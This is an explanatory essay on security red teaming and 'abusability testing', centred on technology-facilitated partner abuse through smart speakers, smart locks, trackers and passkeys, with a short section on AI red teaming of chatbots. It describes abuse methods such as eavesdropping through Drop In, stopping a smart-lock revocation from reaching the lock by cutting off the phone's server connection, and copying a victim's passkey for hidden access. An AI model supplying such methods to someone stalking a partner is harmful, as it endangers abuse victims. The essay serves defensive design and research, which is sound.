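# Red teaming for ethical and social harms, and abusability testing of products

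## How security testing works and whom it treats as the attacker

In red teaming, a group with permission to act as an adversary looks for a system's weaknesses before a real adversary does. Armies used the method first, followed by computer security teams and, in the past few years, the makers of AI models. Most red teams look for ways to break in. In abusability testing, which the technologist Ashkan Soltani proposed publicly in 2019, testers look for ways to harm people with a product that works as designed. Both kinds of testers have to decide who the attacker is, and those in computer security usually assume a stranger without a password.

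A recent court case does not fit that answer well. In November 2026, the Washington Court of Appeals upheld a five-year protection order against a man whose former wife accused him of long-term surveillance. According to Tech Times UK's *Ex-Husband Allegedly Used Amazon Alexa to Spy on Former Wife* (2026), the allegations in the court records include tracking her credit card purchases and getting into her email. In November 2021, two months after a criminal court had forbidden him any contact, he allegedly used the Drop In feature of an Amazon Alexa speaker to connect to the house he had moved out of. The judgment does not establish what he heard or how he still had access to the speaker.

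He could have done this without hacking anything. Drop In is an optional feature that turns Alexa speakers into an intercom. Amazon's *How Does Drop In Work with Alexa?* explains that the light on the receiving speaker pulses green and the audio or video connection begins automatically, without anyone answering. Speakers on the same household account can connect wherever they are, so a husband who moves out but stays on the account can connect to the speaker in his old living room from another address. He can also speak through it. BBC News reported in *Amazon Alexa* that a woman from London, who had access to the Echo speaker in her former boyfriend's home 100 miles away, used an app to shout at his new partner through it.

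Researchers use the term technology-facilitated abuse for harassing, controlling or monitoring a person with everyday technology. *Digital abuse by partners and family members* (anoni.net community, 2026) summarises a German survey that gives a rough idea of how common it is, which court cases cannot show. The survey asked 175 professionals from women's shelters and advice centres about the clients they had seen in the past four weeks. They estimated that technology had played a part in the abuse of about half the women. Most often, the abuser signed in to the woman's accounts, used her phone, or linked her messaging app to his computer. The professionals reported Bluetooth trackers and stalkerware, which secretly monitors a phone, far less often. These figures are estimates, and professionals with an interest in the subject may have been more likely to answer. Stalkerware is designed to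 stay hidden, so the survey may undercount it.

### From a finding to a patch

Work on a product's security often begins with a threat model, a structured account of who might attack, what they want, what they can do and what they could harm. Designers can draw one up before any code exists, when they can address a threat just by changing the plan.

Once there is something to attack, the company can hire people to attack it. In a penetration test, the testers try to break into a defined target, such as one web shop or one office network, within an agreed time, and they list every hole they got through. A red team picks a goal that a real adversary would have, such as copying the customer database, and pursues it by whatever route works, which could be a flaw in the software, a phishing email to an employee or an unlocked side door. Often the defenders do not know about the exercise, so it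 also tests whether they would notice a real attack. Both kinds of testers work under rules of engagement, an agreement on what they may touch. In a bug bounty, the company publishes its rules and pays outsiders who report a real flaw within them.

However the flaw was found, the tester then writes down how to reproduce it, and the company confirms it, ranks it against the other open flaws, changes the code and tests again in case the fix has caused a new problem. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, call red teaming without this follow-up a performance. Microsoft introduced a score called DREAD for the ranking. The team rates each threat from 1 to 10 on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, then adds up the ratings for a total between 5 and 50. Outsiders who find a flaw usually follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure,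 which means telling the maker privately and withholding the details until a fix is out or an agreed deadline has passed.

Security testing assumes that there is something to fix, and usually there is. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) observes that common software flaws tend to come from isolated mistakes, such as a misconfigured access control, and that a small code change often removes them. It also lists exceptions, such as Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors. Spectre has no general patch, so the industry blocks the known attacks where it can and makes the rest harder to carry out. Drop In fits the assumption even less well than Spectre, because nobody made a mistake and a tester would be reporting a feature that does what Amazon says it does.

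The colour in "red team" comes from war games. Majumdar and colleagues trace it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game that the von Reisswitzes, father and son, developed for the Prussian army in the early nineteenth century, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency applied the idea to computers in the 1980s by having independent evaluators attack classified systems as an enemy would. Groups that did similar work for other organisations were called tiger teams. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 the CIA set up a unit called Red Cell, and the US Army began teaching officers at Fort Leavenworth to challenge the assumptions in their own side's plans. Majumdar and colleagues think that challenging plans in this way, which may never involve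 a network, is the real purpose of red teaming, and that the security field and then the AI field narrowed it to breaking things. They want red teams to ask, among other things, whether a system could work against people's interests, a question that might well have led someone reviewing Drop In to think of the former husband.

### Two checklists and the attacker they assume

Analysts rarely build a threat model from scratch. Trainers at Microsoft used to ask engineers to brainstorm threats and found that the exercise went much better with some structure. However, people who use a checklist tend to find only the threats on it.

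The most widely used checklist dates from the 1970s and has three items: confidentiality (only the right people can learn something), integrity (nobody alters it wrongly) and availability (it is there when needed). Turk, Talas and Hutchings (2025) apply it to a bicycle in *Threat Me Right*. An owner will think of theft unprompted. With the checklist, the owner also considers the confidentiality of their current location, the integrity of the frame and cables, and the availability of a bicycle that somebody else has put a lock on.

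STRIDE is a longer list from Microsoft, named for the initials of its six threats. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) presented it as a model for all of the company's product teams to use during design, and security teams across the industry now use it. The examples in the table build on Turk and colleagues' example of a web forum.

| Threat | Meaning | What it damages | Example on a web forum |
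|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | Authentication | A stranger logs in with a member's password and posts under her name |
| Tampering | Changing data without authorisation | Integrity | A hacker rewrites old posts in the database |
| Repudiation | Denying an action one took | Proof of who did what | A member sends threats and then denies it |
| Information disclosure | Seeing data without permission | Confidentiality | An intruder reads members' home addresses |
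| Denial of service | Overwhelming the system | Availability | A flood of traffic takes the site offline |
| Escalation of privilege | Having permissions one should not have | Authorisation | An ordinary member gains a moderator's powers |

Under these security definitions, an attacker is someone who goes beyond what the system allows. In Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework*, tampering means changing data "without authorization" and information disclosure means seeing it "without permission". In a fuller version from Microsoft, spoofing means illegally obtaining and using another user's login. A husband who uses Drop In from the household account stays within what the system allows, because he logs in as himself, changes no data, and has the permissions that came with the set-up.

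Information disclosure is the closest category, and Turk and colleagues put eavesdropping through a smart speaker under it, so STRIDE has a place for the Washington case. But "without permission" doesn't specify whose permission counts. The software checks whether the account has permission, and nobody asks the woman in the room whether she agrees. Other kinds of abuse fit less well. For example, Turk and colleagues find no proper place in the older checklists for gaslighting, in which an abuser secretly changes things around a person until she doubts her own memory.

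An authorised-user adversary is an attacker who holds a legitimate account or administrator rights and so has no need to break in. Security engineers have long worried about insiders of this kind. An employee who copies the client list before resigning has a valid login, and the table's row on repudiation covers a badly behaved member of the forum. In both cases someone with higher permissions can intervene, since an employer can cancel the login and a moderator can ban the member. The checklists work as long as whoever holds the highest permissions is trustworthy, but in a home that person may be the attacker.

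### The administrator as the threat

In *Technology facilitated abuse and the security paradox* (2026), Alice Hutchings criticized the whole technology industry for this gap. Hutchings directs the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre and is one of the three researchers behind *Threat Me Right*. She describes security engineers as guardians who keep the enemy away from the user. In a violent relationship, however, the enemy may be the person who holds the account, pays the bill and administers the devices, so the engineers end up working for the abuser. Find My, activity logs and a doorbell's live feed let an abuser monitor a partner without any technical skill. Terms of service may forbid tracking without consent, but companies check the buyer's credit card rather than whether the tracked person has consented. Intent can't be detected in software either, because a parent checking on a child and a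 partner spying on a partner use the same features in the same way. The paradox in her title is that features companies sell as security make the abused partner less secure.

A case from Greater Manchester, reported by VICE, shows how this works in more detail than the Washington one. A married couple's house had an ELAN system, which ran the alarm, lights and heating from a tablet on the kitchen wall. The husband was the administrator, and the wife mainly used it to switch lights on and off. They separated in 2016. In August 2017 he was upset to read messages on her phone to a man she had dated. Afterwards she told her mother in the kitchen that she no longer loved him, and he soon repeated the conversation to his wife. He later admitted to eavesdropping through an app on his phone. She switched off the tablet's camera and had an IT engineer change the password, but the system logged more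 remote connections in October 2017. ELAN's spokesperson thought the engineer had probably changed only the security system's password and not the one for the overriding administrator account. He said it did not look like a breach, and by the ordinary definition of a breach he was right. A court convicted the husband of stalking and harassment in 2018, but only the harassment conviction was upheld on appeal.

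The timing in both cases supports another of Hutchings's points. The end of a relationship is often the most dangerous time for the person leaving, and the administrator keeps every permission by default, even while living at another address. Revoking access, the standard security remedy, can backfire for someone living with this threat, because an abuser who discovers that the victim is seeking help or hiding her activity may turn violent. Leonie Tanczer, who studies the subject at University College London, gave VICE the same warning about changing passwords.

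Hutchings criticizes companies for offering victims tools instead of designing safer products. Until makers of personal trackers improved their anti-stalking features, a person who suspected a hidden tracker had to know its type, download the matching app, and often scan by hand in one place after another. She wants designers to assume that the administrator may be hostile, to build for a household instead of "the user", and to make secret monitoring hard. Her reasoning comes from a common premise in criminology that anyone can offend in the right circumstances. If any user might become abusive, designers can plan for it. She doubts that technical fixes will be enough by themselves, and compares them to smoke detectors in a building without fire exits.

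Her paper is a short position piece and offers no data to support its claim that the administrator is "often" the threat. The German survey supports the claim in part, since most of the abuse it found took no spyware and, as far as one can tell, no great skill. But an abuser who signs in to a woman's account with her password is not her administrator. Microsoft's STRIDE correctly classes this as spoofing, the first row of the table, but the usual defence, a password, fails against a partner who already knows it or demands it. "The administrator" is therefore too narrow a name for this attacker. In both the cases and the survey, the attacker is someone close enough to the victim to hold valid access or to get it without breaking in.

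### AI red teams

AI developers quickly adopted red teaming from computer security. Majumdar and colleagues recall that when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term unless they had worked in the military or in security. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red teaming exercise up to then. To red team a language model, people mostly write to it and try to draw out false or harmful answers.

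Traditional cyber red teams look mainly for harm to organisations, such as lost money or a damaged reputation, according to Sinha and colleagues. AI red teams also look for harm to people, including harm a chatbot may do to its users' mental health. Sinha and colleagues advise teams that test for such harms to consult psychologists or sociologists, and to provide recovery services for testers who have to read disturbing material. AI red teams also imitate a different kind of attacker. A man who asks a chatbot how to follow his former wife unnoticed has an ordinary account and breaks into nothing, so a red team that tries such requests is already playing an authorised user.

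AI red teaming has lost some of the practices of older cyber red teaming. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. None of the AI papers reported a planning stage before the test or any scanning of the wider system for weak points, and none of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component. They want the two fields to merge because an attacker takes the easiest way in, whichever part of the system it runs through. Others hold that AI differs in kind from ordinary software and needs its own disclosure centres and bug bounties. Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teams concentrate on the model and neglect the people and surroundings it works among, a criticism that matters more for abuse. For example, a team could test the speech recognition in an Alexa speaker for months without learning how someone could abuse its Drop In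 feature.

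## The proposal for abusability testing

Soltani (2019) called on technology companies to look for harmful uses of their products as seriously as they look for security holes. He used "abusability" to mean the possibility that people could exploit a technology to harm others or the world. He presented the idea in *Abusability Testing*, a talk at the Enigma security conference in California on 28 January, and had explained it shortly before in a Wired interview, *Security Isn't Enough. Silicon Valley Needs 'Abusability' Testing*. Soltani was chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive business practices, in 2014, and helped it investigate Google, Facebook and Twitter. He complained that when people used a product for harm, its chief executive often just said that nobody had expected it.

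Soltani argued mainly from the precedent of computer security. Many software companies spent little on security until the 2000s. Then, led by Microsoft, companies hired their own hackers, made security audits a core part of development, brought in outside red teams and paid bug bounties. Soltani had once worked as a security administrator for large companies, where others saw security staff as a cost that got in the way of innovation. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, security people sat among the top executives. He thought abusability could develop in the same way.

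In 2019 Facebook, Twitter and Google had large teams working against abuse. Soltani objected that these teams mostly reacted to user reports, and that very few companies asked outsiders to assess their products. Facebook had a large anti-abuse team during the 2016 US election and still missed its part in spreading disinformation. According to Soltani, such teams had been looking for abuse on the platform, and only later began to ask how someone could use the platform against democracy.

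He wanted companies to study the history of abuse and to compile and classify the known types of attack, as security teams do with software flaws. He also wanted them to predict new harms before release, with help from academics, futurists and even science fiction authors. He thought people had learned more about the pitfalls of AI from the dystopian television series *Black Mirror* than from any White House policy paper. He cited WhatsApp's limits on mass forwarding and the drone maker DJI's no-fly zones as evidence that companies can reduce abuse without taking away their users' freedoms.

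Soltani did not expect regulators to force companies to do any of this. The FTC can act against a company that deceives its customers, but the victims he had in mind often have no relationship with the company and can't claim it deceived them. He appealed instead to companies' fear of bad publicity and of hasty laws such as FOSTA, a controversial 2018 US law against online sex trafficking.

### Abuse cases and misuse cases

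The interview did not cover how a tester should proceed. Software engineers had worked on part of that problem twenty years earlier. They started from the use case, a description of one complete interaction with a system. In a use case for a cash machine, for example, a customer inserts a card, types the PIN and reads the balance.

In *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis*, McDermott and Fox (1999) adapted use cases to describe harmful interactions, for developers who had no security training. They defined an abuse case as a complete interaction whose results harm the system, one of the people or systems that interact with it, or someone else with a stake in it. The harm must actually occur, so an intruder who learns a secret key hasn't completed an abuse case until they do harm with it, for example by posting it on a public website.

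McDermott and Fox used the example of an online laboratory in which students practise attacks and defences. A student might copy another student's solution, so the analyst adds a character called Malicious Student alongside the ordinary Student. They advised this partly because some customers dislike hearing that their own people could be a threat. The analyst describes each attacker's resources, skills and long-term objectives, then works out the smallest abuse of privilege that would do the harm. For a man who listens to his former wife through Drop In, that abuse would be very small, because the household account already gives him everything he needs.

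In 2000, Sindre and Opdahl proposed a similar idea, the misuse case, in *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*. They defined it as a function that the system should not allow. They also suggested defining it as a completed sequence of actions that results in loss for the organisation or some other stakeholder. They drew misuse cases in inverted colours on the same diagram as the use cases, with lines to show which ordinary functions an attacker would exploit. They considered these lines important because attackers can carry out many threats largely through a system's normal functions. In their example of an online shop, a crook uses those functions to flood the system.

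Eavesdropping through Drop In fits the second definition of a misuse case better than the first. It causes the woman a loss, as the second definition requires, but Amazon wants Drop In to exist, so it is hard to call the feature a function that the system should not allow. McDermott and Fox avoid this difficulty by defining abuse through harm alone.

So engineers had a written method that covered insiders, ordinary functions and victims other than the company. But van Deursen and Cannegieter, writing for specialists in software requirements, note that abuse and misuse cases are still not in common use. They also describe an abuse case as something an outsider does to breach a system, which leaves out insiders such as the Malicious Student. Soltani went beyond the older methods by including harm to society as a whole and by calling for companies to budget for the work and let outsiders do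 some of it.

### A name, a database and a toolkit

It is unclear who first used the term "abusability testing". In early 2019 the conference organiser Web Directions, in *The web's essence, or original sin?*, credited the term to the designer Dan Brown. It compared the practice to penetration testing, except that the team would look for misuses before building anything. Web Directions also promoted "Black Mirror brainstorms", Aaron Z Lewis's idea for sessions in which designers imagine the worst outcomes of their own work. In *Black Mirror Brainstorms*, it announced one as the last session of a design event in Melbourne.

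Others were working on the same problem under different names. In April 2018, Koscik's *Identifying Abuse Vectors in Web Applications* set out a plan for a workshop in which groups would spend 15 minutes finding ways to abuse a web application and 30 minutes on solutions. New Design Congress's *On Weaponised Design* discussed systems that allow harm to users while operating within their designed bounds.

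The Mobius Project tried to build the compendium that Soltani had asked for. Chi, one of its founders, describes it as a way to fit abusability testing into product teams' existing routines. The project was a finalist in a student contest at the University of California, Berkeley, and in August 2020 Chi and three others presented the idea at the hacker conference DEF CON (2020). Its database, PlatformAbuse.org, listed product features, the abuses each had led to and possible remedies. *What is Abusability Testing and Why is it Necessary?* (nchi, 2020), an article on the technology site HackerNoon, explains that products in very different industries share features, so a team about to add anonymous posting can look up what happened when others did.

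The article's main examples were Yik Yak and Strava. Yik Yak let people post anonymously to others nearby, with no profiles or passwords. Hate speech, threats and poor moderation derailed it within two years. The exercise app Strava showed users' full names, photos and running routes to strangers. A database of this kind will catch a repeat of either mistake, but it contains only problems that people have already noticed. Soltani also wanted companies to predict abuses that hadn't happened yet.

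*Trust and Abusability Toolkit* (Strohmayer, Slupska and colleagues, 2021), funded with UK public research money, is guidance for designers and developers. It defines abusability as the possibility of malicious actors turning a system into a weapon. The word plays on "usability". Unlike a usability team, which makes things easier to do, an abusability team asks which uses the design should restrict. Strohmayer and colleagues want companies to ask this during both threat modelling and testing, and then to provide ways for people to report abuse and get help. They also want survivors and their advocates to take a real part in the design.

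Their toolkit pairs abusability with trust, which they say designers often treat only as a way to get more people to use a product. Trust can be a fixed status, as when a system gives a trusted user access, but it is also something people do and can stop doing. *Security Through Care* (Slupska, 2021) gives an example from a 2017 Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysis of the August smart lock. Alice makes Bob a co-owner of her lock and then changes her mind. Before she revokes his access, Bob cuts his phone off from August's servers but leaves Bluetooth on, so the revocation doesn't reach the lock through his phone. The analysts called this "alarming in theory but unlikely to be a problem in practice". They reasoned that co-owners can revoke each other's access anyway, so Alice should share ownership only with someone she trusts immensely. Many people would say they trust their husband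 or wife that much when they install the lock, and some of them later separate.

Slupska also counted the attackers in security threat models. Her list of 29 includes seven remote network attackers, two burglars and an arsonist, but does not name an abusive partner. She argues that security analysts systematically leave out this kind of abuse. Five of the entries are "internal adversaries", which could include a partner, but an analyst reading such a general label would be unlikely to think of one.

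### Harm by whom, and to whom

The word "abusability" leaves out who abuses whom. *{Access|Use|Sustain|_}-ability* (2026), a study of such words in research on computer design, points out that turning a verb into an "-ability" removes both the person who acts and the person acted upon. A sentence with the verb "accept" has to state who accepts what, but one with "acceptability" doesn't. People have used "abusability" for at least three different problems.

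In its narrowest sense, "abuse" means that one person uses the product to harm another. Strohmayer and colleagues use the word this way, as do the researchers who study abusive partners. A tester can imitate such an attacker by taking two phones and trying to track somebody.

A product can also harm its users with no attacker involved. The Mobius Project counted unintentional harm as platform abuse, and Web Directions worried about social media that hold people's attention by exploiting their tendency to addiction. Galinkin (2022), in *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle*, distinguishes this from harm between users. For example, a bank's AI system that unfairly turns down loan applicants harms them by itself, while a user who corrupts the system's training data to harm other users is closer to an ordinary attacker. A red team has no attacker to play in the case of the unfair refusals,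 and the bank would learn more by comparing its decisions across groups of applicants.

Soltani's main examples, such as Russian disinformation and extremism on YouTube, were harms to society. These often build up from a very large number of posts and views, most of which would look harmless to a tester examining them one by one. Testers cannot reproduce damage to an election in a lab, so a company has to infer the harm from smaller findings, such as that a fake account is easy to open or that a false story spreads quickly.

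A company that announces an abusability test without saying which kinds of harm it covers could test thoroughly for stalking and learn nothing about disinformation. Soltani's interview was mostly about harm to society, but researchers have since developed their most detailed methods for harm between people who know each other.

### Does the comparison with security hold?

Soltani's precedent is meant to show both that companies can learn to take a neglected risk seriously and that security methods will work on abuse. The second claim is more doubtful because abuse differs from a security flaw in several ways.

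A security tester who copies a customer database doesn't have to persuade anyone that this is bad, but a company told that its feature enables abuse may well reply that the feature is useful, and some users will agree. *Users' Activity Logs* (2026) reports that two participants found Google's records of online activity useful for checking what their children looked at, and another liked the location records because someone could find her if she got lost. The researchers inferred, much as Hutchings argues, that a stalker with access to the account could use the same records.

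However, a tester can often find a fault without asking the company to give up the feature. In *A Framework for Abusability Analysis*, Daffalla, Bhattacharya and colleagues tested passkeys, which replace passwords with a cryptographic key stored on a device. They found that someone who once got hold of a victim's phone and knew her PIN could copy her passkey and keep logging in from another device. At the pharmacy chain CVS, the domain seller Porkbun and TikTok, the victim couldn't detect this access and the researchers found no way to revoke it. Access that is secret or can't be revoked benefits no parent or customer, so it is close to an ordinary flaw even when people disagree about the feature itself. That disagreement is harder to avoid when testing a feature like anonymous posting, which protects some people and exposes others to harm.

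Abuse may also be harder to fix than security flaws. Yik Yak's makers couldn't simply patch out anonymity, because that was what the app offered, and the Mobius Project judged that Strava's attempts to make its sharing feature safer had failed. The comparison with security is still useful here, because security doesn't rely on patches alone. Galinkin notes that security specialists accept that they can't prevent every break-in, so they also work on limiting the damage, detecting attacks and responding to them. Companies can do the same with abuse. For example, a speaker could keep a record of remote connections that everyone in the house can see.

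The most serious difference from security is that the victim of abuse may not be a customer. If hackers steal a shop's card numbers, its customers complain and may leave, but somebody who finds a stranger's tracker in her bag may never have bought anything from the company that made it. Soltani used this point to explain why the FTC could do little. It also weakens the precedent he drew from security, since companies had commercial reasons to invest in security that they may not have for preventing abuse. The Mobius Project answered with figures about trust: 88% of people say that the data they share with a company depends on how much they trust it, and more than a third of people who have suffered harassment change how they behave online. These figures give companies a reason to protect their users, who include more victims than one might expect. In the German survey of women's shelters,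 abusers most often got in through the woman's own accounts or phone, so she was a customer of the company that provided them. The figures give companies little reason to protect people who don't use the product, or a country whose election is harmed by its abuse.

Security teams share a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, which gives each known flaw its own number, so a tester can tell whether someone at another company has already seen it. People who work on abuse have many lists but no shared catalogue. *A Taxonomy-Driven Case Study of Australian Web Resources Against Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2025) found that earlier research often lacked a systematic way to compare forms of abuse, and drew up four new classifications. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026) sorted online requests for help into 11 categories of its own. Most of these are technologies,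 such as email, payment platforms and online games, but one is unauthorised access, which can happen on any of them.

The lack of a catalogue looks like the easiest difference to overcome. Researchers could agree on a list, and the Mobius Project's idea of sorting abuses by feature is a sensible start, since the same few features appear in thousands of products. A public list could also help abusers, a risk that is smaller in security because coordinated disclosure gives a company time to patch a software flaw. If a company never changes a feature, a published abuse keeps working for anyone who reads about it.

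Security engineers also can't do this work alone. In 2019, a speaker at the main security conference of USENIX, the association behind the Enigma conference, gave a history much like Soltani's, according to the programme (USENIX, 2019). Engineers had moved well beyond adding a firewall and antivirus software, but the speaker thought the industry's new problems of safety and trust belonged to sociology, psychology, political science and anthropology as well as computer science. Soltani would probably have agreed, given whom he wanted companies to consult.

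### Who took it up

The security writer Miessler (2019) put the talk first among his favourites in *My Takeaways from ENIGMA 2019*. Since then, academics have done the most visible work under the name "abusability testing".

Daffalla and colleagues turned the idea into a six-stage procedure that begins with choosing an attacker and ends with short descriptions of the abuses that worked. They intended companies to use it before releasing a product, while the design can still change. They examined 19 online services. They knew of little earlier work on auditing systems for abuse. In January 2025 they published their test instructions as spreadsheets, under the title *Passkeys in Interpersonal Threat Models* (2025), so other teams can repeat the tests. Microsoft's research division has a recording of Daffalla presenting the work, *A Framework for Abusability Analysis* (2025). The recording is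 a sign of interest, but it doesn't show that Microsoft's product teams use the method.

Some companies have adopted parts of the practice under other names. IBM's *Mitigating malicious intent with MISUSE threat modelling* describes a method for considering malicious uses of new technology. IBM has also published design principles for products that resist coercive control, meaning one partner's domination of the other's daily life. Eva Galperin, a campaigner against stalkerware, passes these principles on to software developers in her course *Threat Modeling for Intimate Partner Abuse*. But outsiders can't learn from this guidance what IBM found when it examined its own products.

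Soltani talked about social media more than any other field. *Victim-Centred Abuse Investigations and Defenses for Social Media Platforms* (2025) described platforms as still failing to consider how people could use their features maliciously. Its evidence was users' experience of abuse and their criticism of how platforms respond, which doesn't rule out that companies test in private and then fail to act on the results.

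Companies have reasons to keep such tests private. A report on a speaker or tracker would give abusers instructions if it came out before the company had changed the product, and a victim's lawyer could use it to show that the company knew about the risk. AI developers are more open and often publish some of their red teams' findings when they release a model. The public tests of passkeys were done by university researchers after the products were released, which is later than the researchers or Soltani wanted.

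## Working out who could harm whom with a product

Before testers try to abuse a product, they must decide whose behaviour to imitate and who might suffer from it. They record those decisions in a threat model, which for abuse should list the product's features, the people who can reach each feature, the people it could harm, and the adversary's aims and limits. The victim may be the user, a housemate, a stranger, a whole group or the public.

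Shostack says in *Who Are "We"?* that the software industry bases its threat modelling on four questions he wrote to help improve Microsoft's products: what are we making, what could go wrong with it, how will we respond, and did we do a good job? In *Threat Modeling Intimate Partner Violence*, Slupska and Tanczer (2021) worked through the same questions with an abusive partner in mind. They chose an imaginary smart lock modelled on the August lock. Earlier analysts of the August lock had advised owners to share it only with people they trusted immensely.

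The lock consists of a knob on the inside of the door, a phone app and the company's servers. The app opens the door when someone presses a button, or automatically when the phone comes within Bluetooth range, and the system logs who locked or unlocked it. Owners can read the log, invite people and remove them, including other Owners. Guests can only lock and unlock the door. A woman with a Guest account therefore can't see the record of her own comings and goings, but her partner can if he is an Owner. Men are more likely to set up and maintain smart devices at home, so he often will be an Owner.

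Slupska and Tanczer's adversary is a woman's current or former partner who badly wants to monitor or frighten her. He knows her routines and perhaps her passwords, but has no special technical skill. They borrow the term "UI-bound adversary" (UI is short for user interface) for someone who works only through a product's ordinary screens and settings. Turk and Hutchings later proposed a functionality-enabled adversary instead, who gets ideas for misuse from the product's features. Attackers with little technical skill can still do a lot of damage. Shostack cites Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, as saying that people who break no rules of computer security, such as trolls, bullies and spammers, caused the vast majority of harm there.

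Once the features and the adversary are written down, some threats are easy to see. He could lock her out, let himself in, or learn from the log when she leaves and returns. Others take more thought. He could unlock the door just before she gets home, so that she thinks the lock is faulty or the door was never locked. He could try to enter with an unauthorised phone, knowing she will get a notification. He could falsely claim to have had access to her phone, which might frighten her just as much.

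Slupska and Tanczer suggest 19 countermeasures, several of which need a threat model of their own. For example, a simple reset button on the lock would let a woman cut off a former partner after he moves out, but he could also press it to cut her off. They propose making the reset difficult from outside the home and having the lock send a final message to all its users. They admit their model rests on one imaginary product and on interviews and similar studies, and they want later models to use statistics on real cases.

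### The five categories of HARMS

Analysts can work out what could go wrong by using HARMS, a checklist from Turk and colleagues for harm between people. The name is an acronym of its five categories.

| Category | What the abuser does | Questions for the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Causes distress through the product | Which channels could carry harmful messages? Which features could cause a disturbance? |
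| Access and infiltration | Gets in, lets someone else in, or gains more control | Can people get in without permission, share access with outsiders, or permanently hold more access than others? |
| Restrictions | Reduces or removes a legitimate user's access | Can one user limit or remove another? Do some types of account have more power? |
| Manipulation and tampering | Controls other people through the system or its data | Can someone use features or edit data to make another person doubt her memory? Could information from the system help with blackmail? |
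| Surveillance | Observes people without their knowledge | Can someone use the system to spy on daily life? Can users see each other's activity, history or personal data? |

A security analyst would hardly call some of the answers attacks. Turk and colleagues' harassment category includes hateful messages in the text field of a payment, and lights that someone keeps switching on and off remotely. Their access category includes the fact that whoever sets up a device often ends up with more control over it than anyone else.

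Analysts who consider each category separately can miss attacks that combine them. In one example, an abuser watches someone type the PIN of a smart lock, uses it to enter the house, hides a camera and then blackmails the victim with the footage. This attack involves every category except restrictions. Doxxing (finding and publishing someone's personal information) is both surveillance and harassment, although it isn't a clear case of either.

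HARMS is less useful for deciding what to do about a threat. Each STRIDE threat violates a property that engineers know how to protect, so an analyst who finds spoofing will think of better authentication. Turk and colleagues could name such a property for access and surveillance but found it hard to identify broad remedies for the other categories. They also left it to later research to describe the abusers and the places where abuse happens. A working group at the engineering association IEEE has worked on personas, or profiles of typical people, for abusers and their targets.

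### A smart speaker under STRIDE and HARMS

Turk and colleagues tried HARMS on a smart speaker with a voice assistant, such as an Amazon Echo, and then analysed the same speaker with STRIDE. The table compares the results of the two methods.

| What an attacker could do | With STRIDE | With HARMS |
|---|---|---|
| Listen to the room through the speaker | Information disclosure | Surveillance, with drop-in features as the example |
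| Look through past commands | Information disclosure | Surveillance |
| Speak to the device and so act as its owner | Spoofing | Access and infiltration |
| Shut someone out | Denial of service: remove the owner's account, or the microphone | Restrictions: give another adult a child's account |
| Have hateful messages read aloud, or set alarms for the middle of the night | Not listed | Harassment |
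| Delete alarms and appointments so that someone doubts her memory | Not listed | Manipulation and tampering |
| Disconnect the mute button or hide a microphone inside | Tampering | Not listed |
| Edit the logs to blame someone else | Repudiation | Not listed |
| Give voice commands from outside with a laser | Spoofing | Not listed |
| Install malicious software through a fake update | Escalation of privilege | Not listed |

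Both analyses found the eavesdropping. A team that used only STRIDE would have been more likely to miss the hateful messages and the alarms at night, and a team that used only HARMS might never have opened the speaker's case.

In *Human HARMS*, Turk, Talas and Hutchings count four of the five HARMS categories as overlapping with something in STRIDE, with only harassment having no counterpart. Much of the benefit of HARMS therefore seems to come from its wording. When they used STRIDE, the word "tampering" made them think of the speaker's hardware, but under HARMS, where it follows "manipulation", they thought of the victim's calendar. They draw a similar distinction between information disclosure, which concerns stored data and leaks, and surveillance, which concerns watching people. They recommend using several methods together.

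The inventors of HARMS carried out both analyses in this case study, so they already had an abusive partner in mind when they turned to STRIDE. Their STRIDE entry on repudiation mentions gaslighting, which they say elsewhere doesn't fit well into any part of the older checklists. They also write that both methods catch changes to the owner's calendar, but their STRIDE analysis never mentions a calendar. A controlled trial would give separate teams one checklist each, without telling them what the researchers hoped to find, and compare their results with abuses from real cases.

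### The abuser's access and intentions

HARMS sorts abuse mainly by what the abuser does to the victim. *Abuse Vectors*, by Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues, sorts it by the abuser's relation to the device, which makes it easier to see what might stop the abuser. In October 2021 the researchers ran 25,000 Google searches, such as "spy on wife using camera", and collected about 70,000 web pages. They examined 320 of these and found 162 relevant. The pages described abuse with 32 types of device, including kettles, mattresses and tags for paying road tolls. About three quarters mentioned intimate partners as targets. Others mentioned relatives, housemates, neighbours, and hired workers such as nannies.

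They divided the abuse into four "vectors":

- Covert spying: the victim doesn't know that the device is there, or can't find it. She needs a way to detect it.
- Unauthorised access: she knows about the device, but the abuser doesn't own it and shouldn't have access any more. Someone has to revoke his access.
- Repurposing: the abuser owns or shares the device and misuses a secondary function, one that the device could do without. The maker can restrict that function.
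- Intended use: the abuser owns or shares the device and misuses its main function, for example by watching a partner through a security camera. Stephenson and colleagues consider this the hardest vector to deal with.

They class eavesdropping through Drop In as repurposing, because an Echo speaker would still be usable without the feature. But the man in the Washington case had moved out, and a court had forbidden him any contact, so by their definitions his eavesdropping was unauthorised access, like their example of someone who left a shared home and could still control the former partner's thermostat. If he had done it while he lived there, it would have been repurposing. A tester should therefore try Drop In both as a resident and as someone who has moved out, because a fix for one situation may not work for the other.

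Stephenson and colleagues included any plausible method they read about and didn't check whether it worked. Their sources included news reports and victims' own accounts, but also advertisements for spying equipment and warnings about what might happen. The research is good evidence of the range of abuse, at least on English-language pages, but can't show how often each kind occurs.

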